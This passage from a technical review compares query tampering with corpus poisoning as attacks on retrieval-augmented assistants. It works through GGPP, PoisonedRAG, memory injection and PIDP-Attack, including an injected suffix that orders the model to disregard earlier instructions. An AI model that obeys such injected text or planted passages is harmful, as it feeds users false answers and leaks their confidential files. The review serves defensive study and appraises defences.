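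They compared their method with GGPP on four collections, using 1,000 documents and 100 questions from each. On three of them, their best variant brought the target into the top ten for 52% to 57% of questions, about the same as GGPP's 46% to 55%, while adding fewer than three tokens on average. Random suffixes succeeded for 12% to 15%. On the fourth, MS MARCO, both methods reached 100%, but random suffixes reached 76%, so this result is little evidence of either method's skill. The random suffixes' success rate there is also lower for the top twenty (71%) than for the top ten. This can't happen within one set of rankings, so the two numbers either come from separate runs or contain an error.

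Unlike the main GGPP tests, this study measured how the attack affected the model's answers, again without planting any documents. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 32.2% to 23.6% on 500 questions from the SQuAD dataset, and from 78.2% to 66.6% on 500 questions from NQ-Open. The irrelevant passage ranked first for 11.4% of the SQuAD questions, and the model answered only 5.3% of those correctly. Some of them may have been hard to begin with, because the model did slightly better than its overall baseline on the questions where the attack failed.

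An attacker who adds a few optimized tokens to a query spoils some answers but leaves most of the correct ones intact. Rewriting the question is easier, if he can do it. Changing "parental" to "sick" will get the sick leave policy from almost any working retriever, without gradients, scores or thousands of trials. Optimized tokens are mainly useful to someone who can only add text, or who wants the model to answer the original question from the wrong passages. They are also easy to spot if they appear in the employee's text box, since many of the published examples contain meaningless word fragments.

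### Instructions, false context and unrelated facts

Fastowski and colleagues studied additions that act on the model directly. They write Φ(q, a) = 1 if a is a correct answer to the question q, and 0 if it isn't. The model is g, and χ is the change that the attacker makes to the question. The change counts as a man-in-the-middle attack if

Φ(q, g(χ(q))) ≠ Φ(q, a)

where a is the correct answer. The right-hand side is therefore always 1, and the condition means that the model's reply to the changed question is a wrong answer to the original one. Some related research also looks for the smallest change that has this effect. Fastowski and colleagues don't require this, because finding it takes repeated trials and commercial models charge for each call.

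The researchers tested three kinds of change to the query. One example question is who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes, and the answer is Barbara McClintock.

- Misleading instruction (α): the attacker adds an order to respond with a wrong answer, and the model names Albert Einstein.
- False context (β): the attacker puts a false statement before the question, in this case that Marie Curie won the prize, and the model names Curie.
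- Unrelated fact (γ): the attacker puts a statement about something else before the question, in the hope of confusing the model.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of the public datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. To create the false statements, they had GPT-4o turn each correct answer into a sentence and suggest a replacement answer of the same type, such as Spain for Portugal, which they then swapped in. For the unrelated facts, they used a false statement written for a different question.

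Seven models then answered the questions without retrieved documents. The researchers removed the questions that a model got wrong without tampering, then asked each remaining question ten times and took the most common answer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of the remaining questions that the model got wrong after the change. Each figure is the average over the three datasets, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

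| Model | Misleading instruction | False context | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 36.4% | 43.8% | 24.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.7% | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.3% | 69.6% | 30.3% |
| Average | 55.3% | 42.9% | 26.3% |

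Fastowski and colleagues write that false context works better on smaller models. This is only roughly true, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was far less affected than the larger Mistral Nemo and Llama 2.

### Obedience or a failure of memory?

The misleading instruction has the highest average success rate, but it is the weakest evidence that tampering can damage a model's factual knowledge. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly is doing what its user appears to have asked. It may well be able to answer correctly, since it has to avoid the right answer. Fastowski and colleagues say that this attack exploits the model's knowledge, and they suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly because it is good at following instructions. The employee still receives a false answer, but the fault lies with whoever let a stranger alter her query.

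The false context is a better test of memory, although it has a similar difficulty. People often give a model a statement and expect an answer based on it, and RAG systems likewise ask the model to rely on the supplied text instead of its memory. A model that names Marie Curie may therefore be answering from the text it was given.

The unrelated facts can serve as a rough control, since they contain no particular wrong answer for the model to repeat. For GPT-4o, the false context was no more effective than an unrelated fact, and for Llama 3 it was less effective. So what the false statement said doesn't seem to explain most of these two models' failures. The models may have been barely able to answer some of the questions in the first place. The scoring also adds some noise because it checked for the expected words, so a correct answer in different words would count as wrong.

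Fastowski and colleagues left out retrieval so that any loss of accuracy would come from the model alone. Their tests therefore don't show how the HR assistant would respond to a false claim about parental leave. It might do better than the models they tested, because the genuine policy in its prompt would contradict the claim. But it might do worse if the added text changes the search. A statement about Marie Curie could make the search return passages about her and miss the one about McClintock, leaving nothing to contradict the false premise. The tested models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

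### Detecting tampering from the model's uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities show how certain it is. Fastowski and colleagues used them to look for signs of tampering, recording each answer's average token probability, perplexity and entropy. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the ten most likely tokens at each position.

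The misleading instruction had a clear effect on token probabilities, lowering GPT-4o-mini's average on TriviaQA from 0.95 to 0.75. This makes sense because a question with one right answer has many wrong ones, and the instruction doesn't specify which to give. A false statement supplies a particular wrong answer, so the model should be less uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini, which false context misled most often, even had slightly lower entropy with the false statement than without it on all three datasets.

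For each model, the researchers trained classifiers on the three measures to distinguish tampered questions from untouched ones. They report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. A classifier gives each answer a suspicion score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of tampered cases the classifier catches against the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

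For example, suppose three tampered answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a tampered answer with an honest one. The tampered answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

Averaged over the models, the classifier for the misleading instruction reached an AUC of 94.8%, compared with 89% for unrelated facts and 86.7% for false context. A general classifier meant to catch all three did worse than the specialized ones, which matters because a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of tampering to expect.

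AUC also doesn't depend on how rare tampering is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered questions and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered ones. If an attacker changes 10 questions out of 10,000, the detector will catch nine of them and raise 999 false alarms. An employee who gets a warning on one in ten questions will soon stop reading the warnings.

Hu and colleagues also built two detectors that examine the encoder's internal activity for traces of a GGPP prefix. The simpler one reached AUCs between 86.4% and 100%. But the benign examples in this test also had artificial prefixes, made from words in the correct passage. So the test shows that the detector can distinguish the two kinds of prefix, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag ordinary questions.

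Wang and Yu report that an existing detector scored an AUC of 20% on their suffixes, which means it usually rated tampered questions as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 80%. Wang and Yu conclude that tampered questions are almost indistinguishable from normal ones, but a detector that couldn't distinguish them would score about 50%.

All these detectors look for something abnormal in the question or in how the model handles it. "How many days of sick leave do I get?" is a normal question, and the model can answer it with complete confidence.

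### Using the employee's permissions

An attacker may also want a correct answer to a question he isn't entitled to ask, such as the one about the reorganization plan. If the HR assistant answers it using the employee's access rights, the assistant is a "confused deputy" in computer security terms, because someone without authority has gotten it to misuse the employee's.

Access controls on the documents don't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read the plan. They do limit the damage, since the attacker can't get anything she couldn't open herself. An intern's queries may therefore be of little use to him, while those of the head of HR could expose salaries, medical notes and disciplinary files.

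The attacker can steal information this way without using an optimized prefix or misleading the model, but he needs a way to get the answer. If he operates a two-way gateway, he already sees the answer, and he can hide the theft by adding his question to the user's and removing his part of the reply before it reaches her. An attacker who can only add text to a pasted paragraph needs a second weakness, like the hidden image in Samoilenko's demonstration.

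If the assistant has tools, an attacker who changes the question can do harm without ever seeing an answer, for example by making the assistant email a file to the wrong person. The designers can have the assistant ask the employee to confirm such actions, which works if the attacker controls only the text she pastes. Confirmation is less useful against the operator of a gateway, who can answer "yes" for her because the request and her reply both pass through the gateway.

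The evidence for this effect comes from demonstrations on particular products, such as those by LayerX and Varonis. These show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. Hu and colleagues, Wang and Yu, and Fastowski and colleagues measured success rates, but their experiments used public facts and gave the models no private files or tools.

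## How control of the query differs from write access to the corpus

An attacker with write access to the corpus can add or change documents that the HR assistant may later retrieve, but he can't change the employee's question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes a narrower form of this access, in which the attacker adds one document per target question and can't edit or delete existing ones.

In the earlier formula for an answer, query tampering changes q. Planting a set of documents Γ changes the corpus D instead:

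y = F(q, R(q, D ∪ Γ), P)

Here R(q, D ∪ Γ) is the passages the retriever finds for q once the planted documents are in the corpus. The employee asks her real question, and the attacker has to write something the retriever will find for it.

### How PoisonedRAG works

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). A copy of the question would rank very high but give the model no answer, while a false statement might convince the model but rank too low to be retrieved.

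Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage by joining two texts, written S ⊕ I. GPT-4 writes I, a false text of about 30 words. They test I by giving it to a model as the only context for the question, and ask GPT-4 for a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. S makes the passage easy to retrieve. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is the target question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's gradients can optimize S further, but this barely helped in the main tests.

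For the HR assistant, such a passage would be the question about parental leave followed by a few sentences stating that the company now grants ten days.

The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. When PaLM 2 wrote the replies and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the chosen false answer appeared in the reply for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

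On Natural Questions, the question alone achieved 3% and the false text alone achieved 69%, so both parts contributed. On HotpotQA, the false text alone reached 100%, presumably because it already resembled the question closely enough to be retrieved.

These rates depend on a setting that favors the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the planted passages could fill the model's entire context. The attack success rate fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. It was also lower against an agent that ran its own searches, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

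### Attacks and defences since then

Later researchers have tried to plant less text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. Five planted passages therefore easily outnumber the relevant ones, but planting five takes more effort and is easier to notice than planting one. Zhang and colleagues plant a single passage, which claims that the correct answer is outdated and that recent data supports the false one.

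In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested several attacks with one planted document per question. PoisonedRAG's ASR was 48.2%, about half the originally reported figure. The number of documents can't explain the whole drop, because Qian also used a different answering model and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer. Qian's own attack used more natural prose and reached 57.5%. Human reviewers flagged 14.7% of its documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% for PoisonedRAG and 7.3% for harmless texts. The ASR of Qian's attack fell from 59.8% to 41.5% as the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, because the planted document had to compete with more genuine ones.

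A planted document also has to survive chunking and reranking. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at its smallest chunk size, 128, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. The paper puts the level needed to survive reranking at about 70%. This matters most for long planted documents. The original PoisonedRAG passages were short enough that they would normally fit in one chunk, if the chunk sizes are in tokens.

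Some defences look for passages that resemble each other too closely. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, in *Divide and Doubt*, using 100 HotpotQA questions and three models. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on about 90% of questions without a defence and about 2% with either defence. Chen and colleagues then wrote the planted passages in different styles and used one passage to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. Without access to the retriever, this attack succeeded on 29% of questions against TrustRAG and 26% against SeCon-RAG. With the retriever's gradients, it succeeded on 36% and 38%.

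Another defence is to have the model answer from each passage separately and take a majority vote. Qian combined this with reranking and a mix of keyword and embedding search, which reduced his attack's success rate from 57.5% to 25.6% but made the system about six times slower. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that voting requires many retrieved documents that can each answer the question alone, which is rare in practice. They propose defending during the search instead, for example by hiding parts of a document to see whether its similarity to the question depends on a few suspicious words. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences similarly did better than single ones but still left some risk.

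Many defences have been tested less rigorously than their scores suggest. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do, and 12 didn't report how often the defence rejected legitimate documents. Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages. The retriever still found 93% of them, but a filter called RAGuard missed 76% of the poisoned passages instead of 19%. The filter had apparently relied heavily on the copied question, which an attacker can leave out.

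### The two kinds of access compared

| | Control of the query | Write access to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached | People whose questions pass through the point he controls | Anyone who asks about the subject and may open the document |
| Questions reached | Any question they ask | Questions close enough to the planted text |
| Need to predict the question | None if he can read it; otherwise his addition must suit every question | He must guess the subject, but seldom the exact words |
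| After his access ends | The changes usually stop | The document keeps working until someone removes it |
| Authority of his text | A request from the user | Source material |
| False evidence | None, only a choice among genuine documents | A false document behind a real citation |
| Traces left | A question that looks ordinary in the logs | A document, often with an author and an edit history |
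| Who can detect it | Someone who can compare the question at two points | The corpus owner, or any reader who knows the facts |

### Users and questions

An extension affects the people who have installed it, and a gateway affects everyone behind it. Either can also single out one person, such as the head of HR. A planted page can't easily do that because it reaches whoever asks a matching question, unless the subject concerns only one person or the document's permissions exclude everyone else. Those permissions also limit the attacker. If the assistant enforces access rights, a page in a folder that only the legal team can open will not mislead the rest of the company.

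An attacker who plants a document has to decide in advance what it will be about. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks on a family of future ones. PoisonedRAG is the first kind, but it doesn't depend on the exact wording of the questions. When Zou and colleagues paraphrased the questions before the search, the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. An attacker who expects questions about parental leave can therefore succeed without knowing how employees will phrase them.

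Planted text has more difficulty affecting related questions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the planted text claims that we live in the 19th century. Their simpler attack makes the model say so when a user asks what century it is, but the model still answers "no" to "Are we living in the 19th century?" A second version rewrites the planted text as connected false information to affect such questions too. *MIRAGE* generates questions that people might ask about a fact and optimizes one document to match them. This widens the range of questions, but the document is still about that fact.

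An extension that can read the text box doesn't need to predict the user's question. The attacker that Wang and colleagues assume doesn't need to predict it either, but the attacker's fixed suffix has to work for every question.

### Authority and evidence

Text that an attacker adds to a question carries the user's authority, while a poisoned passage normally counts only as source material.

An attacker who controls the query has a clear advantage in giving the system orders over one who can only write to the corpus. But a false number has more authority in a document than in the question, because the document is supposed to provide the answer.

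Chen and colleagues' experiments support this distinction. Without a defence, planted passages telling the model to give a false answer succeeded on 41% to 59% of the HotpotQA questions, depending on the model. PoisonedRAG's passages, which present the false answer as a fact, succeeded on 89% to 91%. Zou and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the same dataset, 93% against 99%, with an older model. On their other two datasets, the instructions also reached the top five less often, so those results are weaker evidence of which passages the model accepted.

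The difference matters when a user checks a citation. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that she gets ten days of leave and cites a page. If an attacker has added a false premise to her question, she can open the cited policy and find the correct number. If he planted the page, she finds "ten days" there too, so checking it makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies an attacker who can neither change the query nor write to the corpus. He rewrites passages after the search and before the application assembles the prompt, for instance in a compromised cache, so he can't change which passages the retriever selects. He can give the model a false figure, but if the original document is intact, the citation will lead the employee to the correct figure. The same applies to a router that alters the passages in a finished prompt.

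### Traces and detection

A planted document has to stay in the corpus to work, so the people who maintain the corpus can find it. A company wiki usually records who created a page and when, but the search software may not. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a common library for searching embeddings, doesn't track document ownership or write permissions, so the surrounding system has to keep those records. Even with such records, somebody who is allowed to edit the wiki won't stand out just by editing it.

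Investigators can also trace a bad answer back to the sources responsible for it. Tran and colleagues call this traceback and treat it as a separate stage of defence. If the assistant logs which passages it used, an administrator who finds the false leave page can list every answer that drew on it.

There is no equivalent list for a changed question. The server's log shows that an employee asked about sick leave, which is an ordinary question. The change shows up only if someone compares the log with what she typed. Many tools for detecting poisoned documents don't check for this. *RAGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to the filter of the same name that Kumar and Sahaym tested, describes a defence that explicitly assumes the questions reaching it are clean.

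### A firm with 1,000 staff

In a hypothetical firm, 1,000 employees each ask the HR assistant five questions a day, for a total of 5,000. One attacker has a malicious extension on 10 employees' machines, which intercepts 10 × 5 = 50 questions a day, on any subject. Another attacker has planted a page about parental leave, the subject of 1% of all questions. That page is relevant to 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 questions a day, from any employee.

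| | Extension on 10 machines | Planted page on one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Questions touched per day | 50 | 50 |
| Questions touched in 20 working days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different employees affected in that time | 10 | About 630 |
| Subjects | Any | Parental leave |

The figure of 630 holds if each question about leave is equally likely to come from any employee. The expected number of different people asking is then 1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 632. Expectant parents would ask more often than others, so the true number would be lower.

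The two daily totals match because the extension is on 1% of the machines and the page concerns 1% of the questions. They would also match if both shares were 5%. A gateway that carries everyone's questions affects all 5,000, which no page on a single subject can do.

Tampering with a question doesn't guarantee a different answer. If the planted page succeeded as often as a single PoisonedRAG document did in Qian's test, about 24 of the 50 employees who asked about leave that day would get the false number. The extension would probably succeed more often if it replaced the question, because it doesn't have to outrank any genuine page.

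Suppose the firm removes the extension from all 10 machines after 20 days. From the next question on, the assistant receives what those employees type. But removing the extension doesn't erase the answers they already have, undo anything they did because of those answers, recover any files the attacker copied or delete any tampered messages from their chat histories. The extension may also have changed up to 1,000 past questions. If it changed only some of them, the server's logs may not show which.

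By contrast, if the firm closes the account of the attacker who planted the page but doesn't know about the page, the page stays in the corpus and affects another 50 questions a day. After 20 more working days the total is 2,000, and the attacker needed no access to affect the second thousand.

Even deleting the page may not stop the attack immediately, because the assistant searches an index that contains its own copies of the passages. If the firm rebuilds that index once every five working days, the deleted page could affect up to 250 more questions. Tran and colleagues mention a related case in which researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone. Once the passage has been removed from the index and any caches, no new search can find it, so a single removal protects all 1,000 employees. But if an honest colleague has meanwhile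 copied "ten days" into a handbook for new managers, the false number now has a second, apparently independent source.

### Is control of the query the stronger position?

Control of the query arguably gives an attacker more power than write access to the corpus. An attacker who can read and rewrite a user's questions can adapt to each one, give the system instructions with the user's authority, and use her permissions to reach confidential files. He also doesn't have to compete with genuine documents for a place in the top-k results, so he avoids the decline in success that Qian measured in larger corpora.

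This argument is convincing when the attacker wants to steal information. A planted page about parental leave can mislead people, but it doesn't send anything back to the attacker. To steal data, the attacker would also have to add instructions that the model follows and find a way to get the data out, which is indirect prompt injection and has the same obstacles.

The case for tampering with queries is much weaker if the attacker wants many people to believe a particular falsehood for a long time. A page planted in the corpus reaches employees whose machines the attacker never touched, supports the lie with a document, and keeps working after the attacker loses access. An extension that changes queries on 10 machines can't do any of that, and even a gateway can't put a false document behind a citation just by changing queries.

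The difficulty of gaining each kind of access also matters, but it varies too much between deployments to say which is generally easier. *TriShieldRAG* points out that anyone who can edit a shared wiki page already has write access and needs no special knowledge of the system. For public sources, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If only two people maintain a closed HR corpus, getting a malicious extension onto an employee's laptop might be easier than gaining write access. *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether any particular deployment would give its attacker the access he needs, so a company can't use its results to judge how exposed it is.

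The published success rates don't show which attacker is stronger, because the studies define success differently. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains one particular false answer, Fastowski and colleagues accept any wrong answer, and the main tests by Hu and colleagues count retrieved passages. An attacker who wants to read confidential files or control individual conversations gains more from controlling the query than from write access to the corpus, but one who wants to spread a lasting falsehood does not.

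### When a message becomes a document

The comparison holds only if the assistant discards questions after answering them. Many assistants keep them, so an attacker who can change one message may gain a kind of write access.

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack on agents that log their conversations and search the log when a new question comes in. The attacker submits a single message, directly or through a compromised tool, and the agent stores it with its reply. When a user later asks about the same topic, the agent retrieves that record and reads the attacker's text again. The agent normally doesn't retrieve the record for questions on other topics, so it seems to work properly.

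A malicious gateway could add such a message to one of the employee's questions about leave. Even if the firm removed the gateway that evening, the record would still be there when she asked about leave a month later. Nobody would have tampered with her new question, and the search for it would work correctly. Microsoft found companies seeking the same kind of persistence with their "Summarize with AI" links. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) likewise considers poisoned memories more durable than injected prompts and harder to detect.

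If each employee has a separate agent memory, the attacker has written to a corpus with one reader, but if all employees share a memory, he can reach people whose questions he never handled. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack on a shared memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't alter other people's questions or edit the memory directly. He asks harmless-looking questions about his victim, with added text that leads the agent to write misleading reasoning steps. The agent saves these steps as an example of how to handle such a request. When another user asks about the victim, the agent retrieves the example and follows it, and may look up a different person's prescription.

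MINJA gives the attacker write access through the chat window. It involves no query tampering in the sense used here, because he writes his own questions and the later user's question stays intact. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls this indirect injection and contrasts it with direct injection, where the attacker can write a few records into the memory himself. The records don't have to contain an obvious falsehood. According to *The Envelope Layer* (2026), an attack called MemoryGraft plants accounts of supposedly successful tasks, because agents tend to imitate remembered successes.

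Indexing can have the same effect without any memory feature. Suppose the firm adds answered questions to a searchable list. The extension changes an employee's question to "The company has cut parental leave to ten days. How many days do I get?", the model answers from that false premise, and "ten days" goes into the list. The assistant can then retrieve that entry for her colleagues and cite it. The attacker has put a false document into the corpus while controlling only the query. A reviewer could stop this by checking each entry against the policy, and not just for plausibility, before it is indexed.

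In agentic RAG, an attacker can also use write access to the corpus to tamper with a user's query. For example, he could write in a planted page that the parental leave policy has moved and that the model should search for the sick leave policy instead. If the model complies, text that the employee never endorsed has changed the retrieval key.

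## What happens when an attacker controls both

An attacker who can change the employee's question and also plant pages in the company wiki gets an answer of the form

y = F(q', R(q', D ∪ Γ), P)

Here q' is the changed question and Γ is the set of planted pages. With write access alone, the attacker has to write a page that suits the user's question, but if he can also edit the question, he can change it to suit his page.

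Wang and colleagues tested this combination in March 2026. The name of their method, PIDP-Attack, stands for prompt injection and database poisoning.

### How PIDP-Attack works

The attacker needs access to both the user's questions and the corpus. He controls a client plug-in, a reverse proxy or some middleware that handles the questions, and uses it to append the same short suffix to each one. He also gets a few passages indexed, perhaps through an automatic import, a site that accepts contributions, or a break-in to the indexing software. He can't change the model, the retriever or the developer's instructions.

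The first phase happens before the user asks a question. The attacker picks a target question S and uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write a false answer and five supporting passages of about 100 words each. In one example, S is "Who directed *Inception*?" and the false answer is Michael Bay. The attacker puts S at the start of each passage, much as PoisonedRAG does with the user's question, and plants all five.

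The second phase happens each time a user sends a question. The compromised component appends a suffix with three parts: text implying that the assistant has already finished its task, an order to disregard earlier instructions, and S. The system searches with the question and suffix together. Since the planted passages also contain S, they rank highly whatever the user asked. The model then reads the question, the suffix, and passages that all give the same false answer to S. The attack succeeds if the reply contains that answer. In the example, the user asks which acts were passed in 2010 and gets the reply "Michael Bay".

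The paper's algorithm includes a step that optimizes the suffix, but according to its implementation notes, the suffix was a fixed template. The results therefore apply only to one hand-written suffix. An optimized suffix might work better or be harder to spot, but the paper doesn't test one.

### The main results

Wang and colleagues tested eight models, from Qwen2 7B to Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same three datasets as PoisonedRAG. They planted five passages, retrieved the top five, and asked each model 100 questions per dataset. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's results. The last two columns show how many of the five retrieved passages were planted.

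| Dataset | PIDP's target question | PoisonedRAG ASR | PIDP ASR | Planted, PoisonedRAG | Planted, PIDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Who appears in a certain music video | 91.8% | 99.5% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA | Whether two buildings are in the same neighbourhood | 97.0% | 99.4% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| MS MARCO | The date of Groundhog Day | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| All three | | 92.0% | 98.1% | | |

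On Natural Questions, PIDP beat PoisonedRAG by 4 to 16 percentage points on seven of the eight models. On HotpotQA, the two attacks scored the same on five models, mostly because PoisonedRAG had already reached 100%.

On MS MARCO, PIDP succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG even though fewer of its passages reached the top five, so better retrieval can't explain the gain. The instruction in the suffix may have made the model more likely to repeat the false answer, or PIDP's target question, the date of Groundhog Day, may be easier to attack than the average MS MARCO question. PoisonedRAG had to plant a different false answer for each of the 100 questions, while PIDP needed only one per dataset. PIDP's 98.1% success rate therefore comes from 2,400 replies but only three target questions.

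The average also leaves out some models that Wang and colleagues mention but don't include in their main table. PIDP did worse than PoisonedRAG on some of these models, and others refused under every attack. Wang and colleagues don't name the models or give their scores. PIDP did worse mainly on smaller models, on models inclined to refuse, and in settings with less reliable retrieval.

An attacker with both kinds of access doesn't always do better. GGPP, which optimizes a prefix for each question, averaged 82.9% in these tests, less than PoisonedRAG. One of the paper's tables lists GGPP as not changing the corpus, but another shows that it also had planted passages written for each question. On MS MARCO, only about three of its five planted passages reached the top five results, so the prefix may have made the search less likely to return them.

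### A false answer to which question?

A successful PoisonedRAG attack is far more likely to deceive the user than a successful PIDP attack. Under PoisonedRAG, an employee who asks about parental leave reads a false number of days. Under PIDP with a target question about parental leave, an employee who asks where she may park is told "ten days". She will probably notice that this doesn't answer her question and try again. The comparison of 98.1% with 92% doesn't account for this difference.

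An irrelevant answer can still do harm. A program that passes the reply directly to another program may not detect the change of subject. An attacker who wants to make the assistant useless, or to put an advertisement in every reply, doesn't need the user to believe that the reply answers her question. Some employees will also ask about parental leave themselves. PIDP gives them a believable false answer, but an ordinary planted page could have misled them without any change to the query.

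The test for success is also weak for both methods, because it checks only whether the false answer appears as a string of characters. On HotpotQA, PIDP's false answer is "yes", which a model might also give as an honest reply to another question. Results from two of the comparison attacks support this suspicion. One appended an optimized string to the query without planting any passages, and averaged 3.1% success. The other planted a fixed set of passages without changing the query, and averaged 1.9%. All the successes of both attacks were on HotpotQA.

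*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured how much this kind of test can mislead, using PoisonedRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions. Without any attack, the attacker's string appeared in 8 to 19 answers, depending on the model. With one planted passage and Llama 3 8B, it appeared in 60 answers, but a second model acting as judge found that 35 of those endorsed the false answer and was unsure about nine of the 100. A reply such as "One document says March 15, but this is wrong" would count as a successful attack under the string test. The paper didn't test PIDP, so nobody knows how far PIDP's scores would fall under a stricter judge.

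### Changing the query without planting anything

Wang and colleagues also tested the suffix with a clean corpus to separate the two halves of the attack. Their overview table lists an average success rate of 45.8% for this version and 98.1% for the full attack, but the two rates measure different things.

The full attack's score requires the exact false answer. For the clean corpus, the researchers used a looser test that a reply also passes if it contains at least one significant word from the target question. They did this because the strict test often gave scores near zero. The 45.8% is the mean of nine results, from three small models on three datasets:

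| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 41% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 98% | 15% |

The average covers a range from 0% to 98%. The looser test is also unreliable. It would pass "Groundhog Day is on February 2", although that is true, and fail "February 2" on its own, even though the model has dropped the user's question and answered the attacker's. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from how briefly they answer.

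Without retrieval, the suffix scored 0% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO for all three models, and between 4% and 74% on HotpotQA. This suggests that changing the search contributes a lot to redirecting some models, though the same doubts about the test apply.

These results suggest that controlling the query can sometimes make a system answer a different question, but this attacker needed planted passages to get a particular false answer reliably. The near-zero strict scores don't measure an attacker's chances of making the system retrieve a confidential document, because that attack doesn't depend on a false answer.

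The paper doesn't report the opposite test, with PIDP's passages planted and the suffix removed. The passages alone would probably have no effect on users who ask about something else. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) provides some evidence for this. It plants one document that has a known question as its title, and the retriever returned that document for none of 100 unrelated questions.

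### How many planted passages the attack needs

Wang and colleagues planted one to five passages and kept the number retrieved at five. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two planted passages were enough for a success rate above 95%. On MS MARCO, the rate rose from about 30% with one passage to more than 90% with five.

They attribute the poor result with one passage on MS MARCO to retrieval, since the F1 score was below 30%. F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted (precision) with the share of planted passages that the system retrieved (recall):

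F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the attacker plants one passage and the system retrieves five, precision can't exceed 1/5. Even if the retriever finds the passage every time, F1 is only 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or about 33%. A score slightly below 30% could therefore mean the retriever found it almost nine times out of ten. The model may often have received the passage with the false date of Groundhog Day but based its answer on the other four.

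The attack also succeeds less often when the system retrieves more passages than the attacker has planted, as with PoisonedRAG. With five planted passages, the success rate for Qwen2.5 7B on MS MARCO fell from 97% when the system retrieved five passages to 82% when it retrieved ten. At ten, at least half of the passages are genuine.

The experiment favoured the attacker in two further ways. The prompt told the model to answer from the retrieved passages but had no protection against instructions hidden in the question, because the researchers wanted to measure the risk without defences. They also tested only one retriever, Contriever, and left other types to future work.

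### Does the attacker need to know the question?

Wang and colleagues say PIDP's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to know what users will ask. This is true of the planting phase. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats a corpus attacker's knowledge of the question as a matter of degree, and points out that two or four words reveal more of a short question than of a long one. PIDP's attacker doesn't need to know any of the question's words, because his passages only have to match the words he will add himself.

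An attacker can target many questions without altering the query. Tran and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which optimizes a small shared set of planted texts for many questions at once. It requires access to the retriever's internals, and its success depends on how well the attacker's sample of questions represents the real ones. PIDP needs neither that access nor a representative sample, but the attacker must be able to alter the question before it reaches the retriever.

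An attacker with that access can usually read the question too, and Wang and colleagues describe him as intercepting it, so he has little reason to send the same suffix with every question. He could ignore the parking question and wait for someone to ask about leave, which would avoid the irrelevant answers that reveal PIDP.

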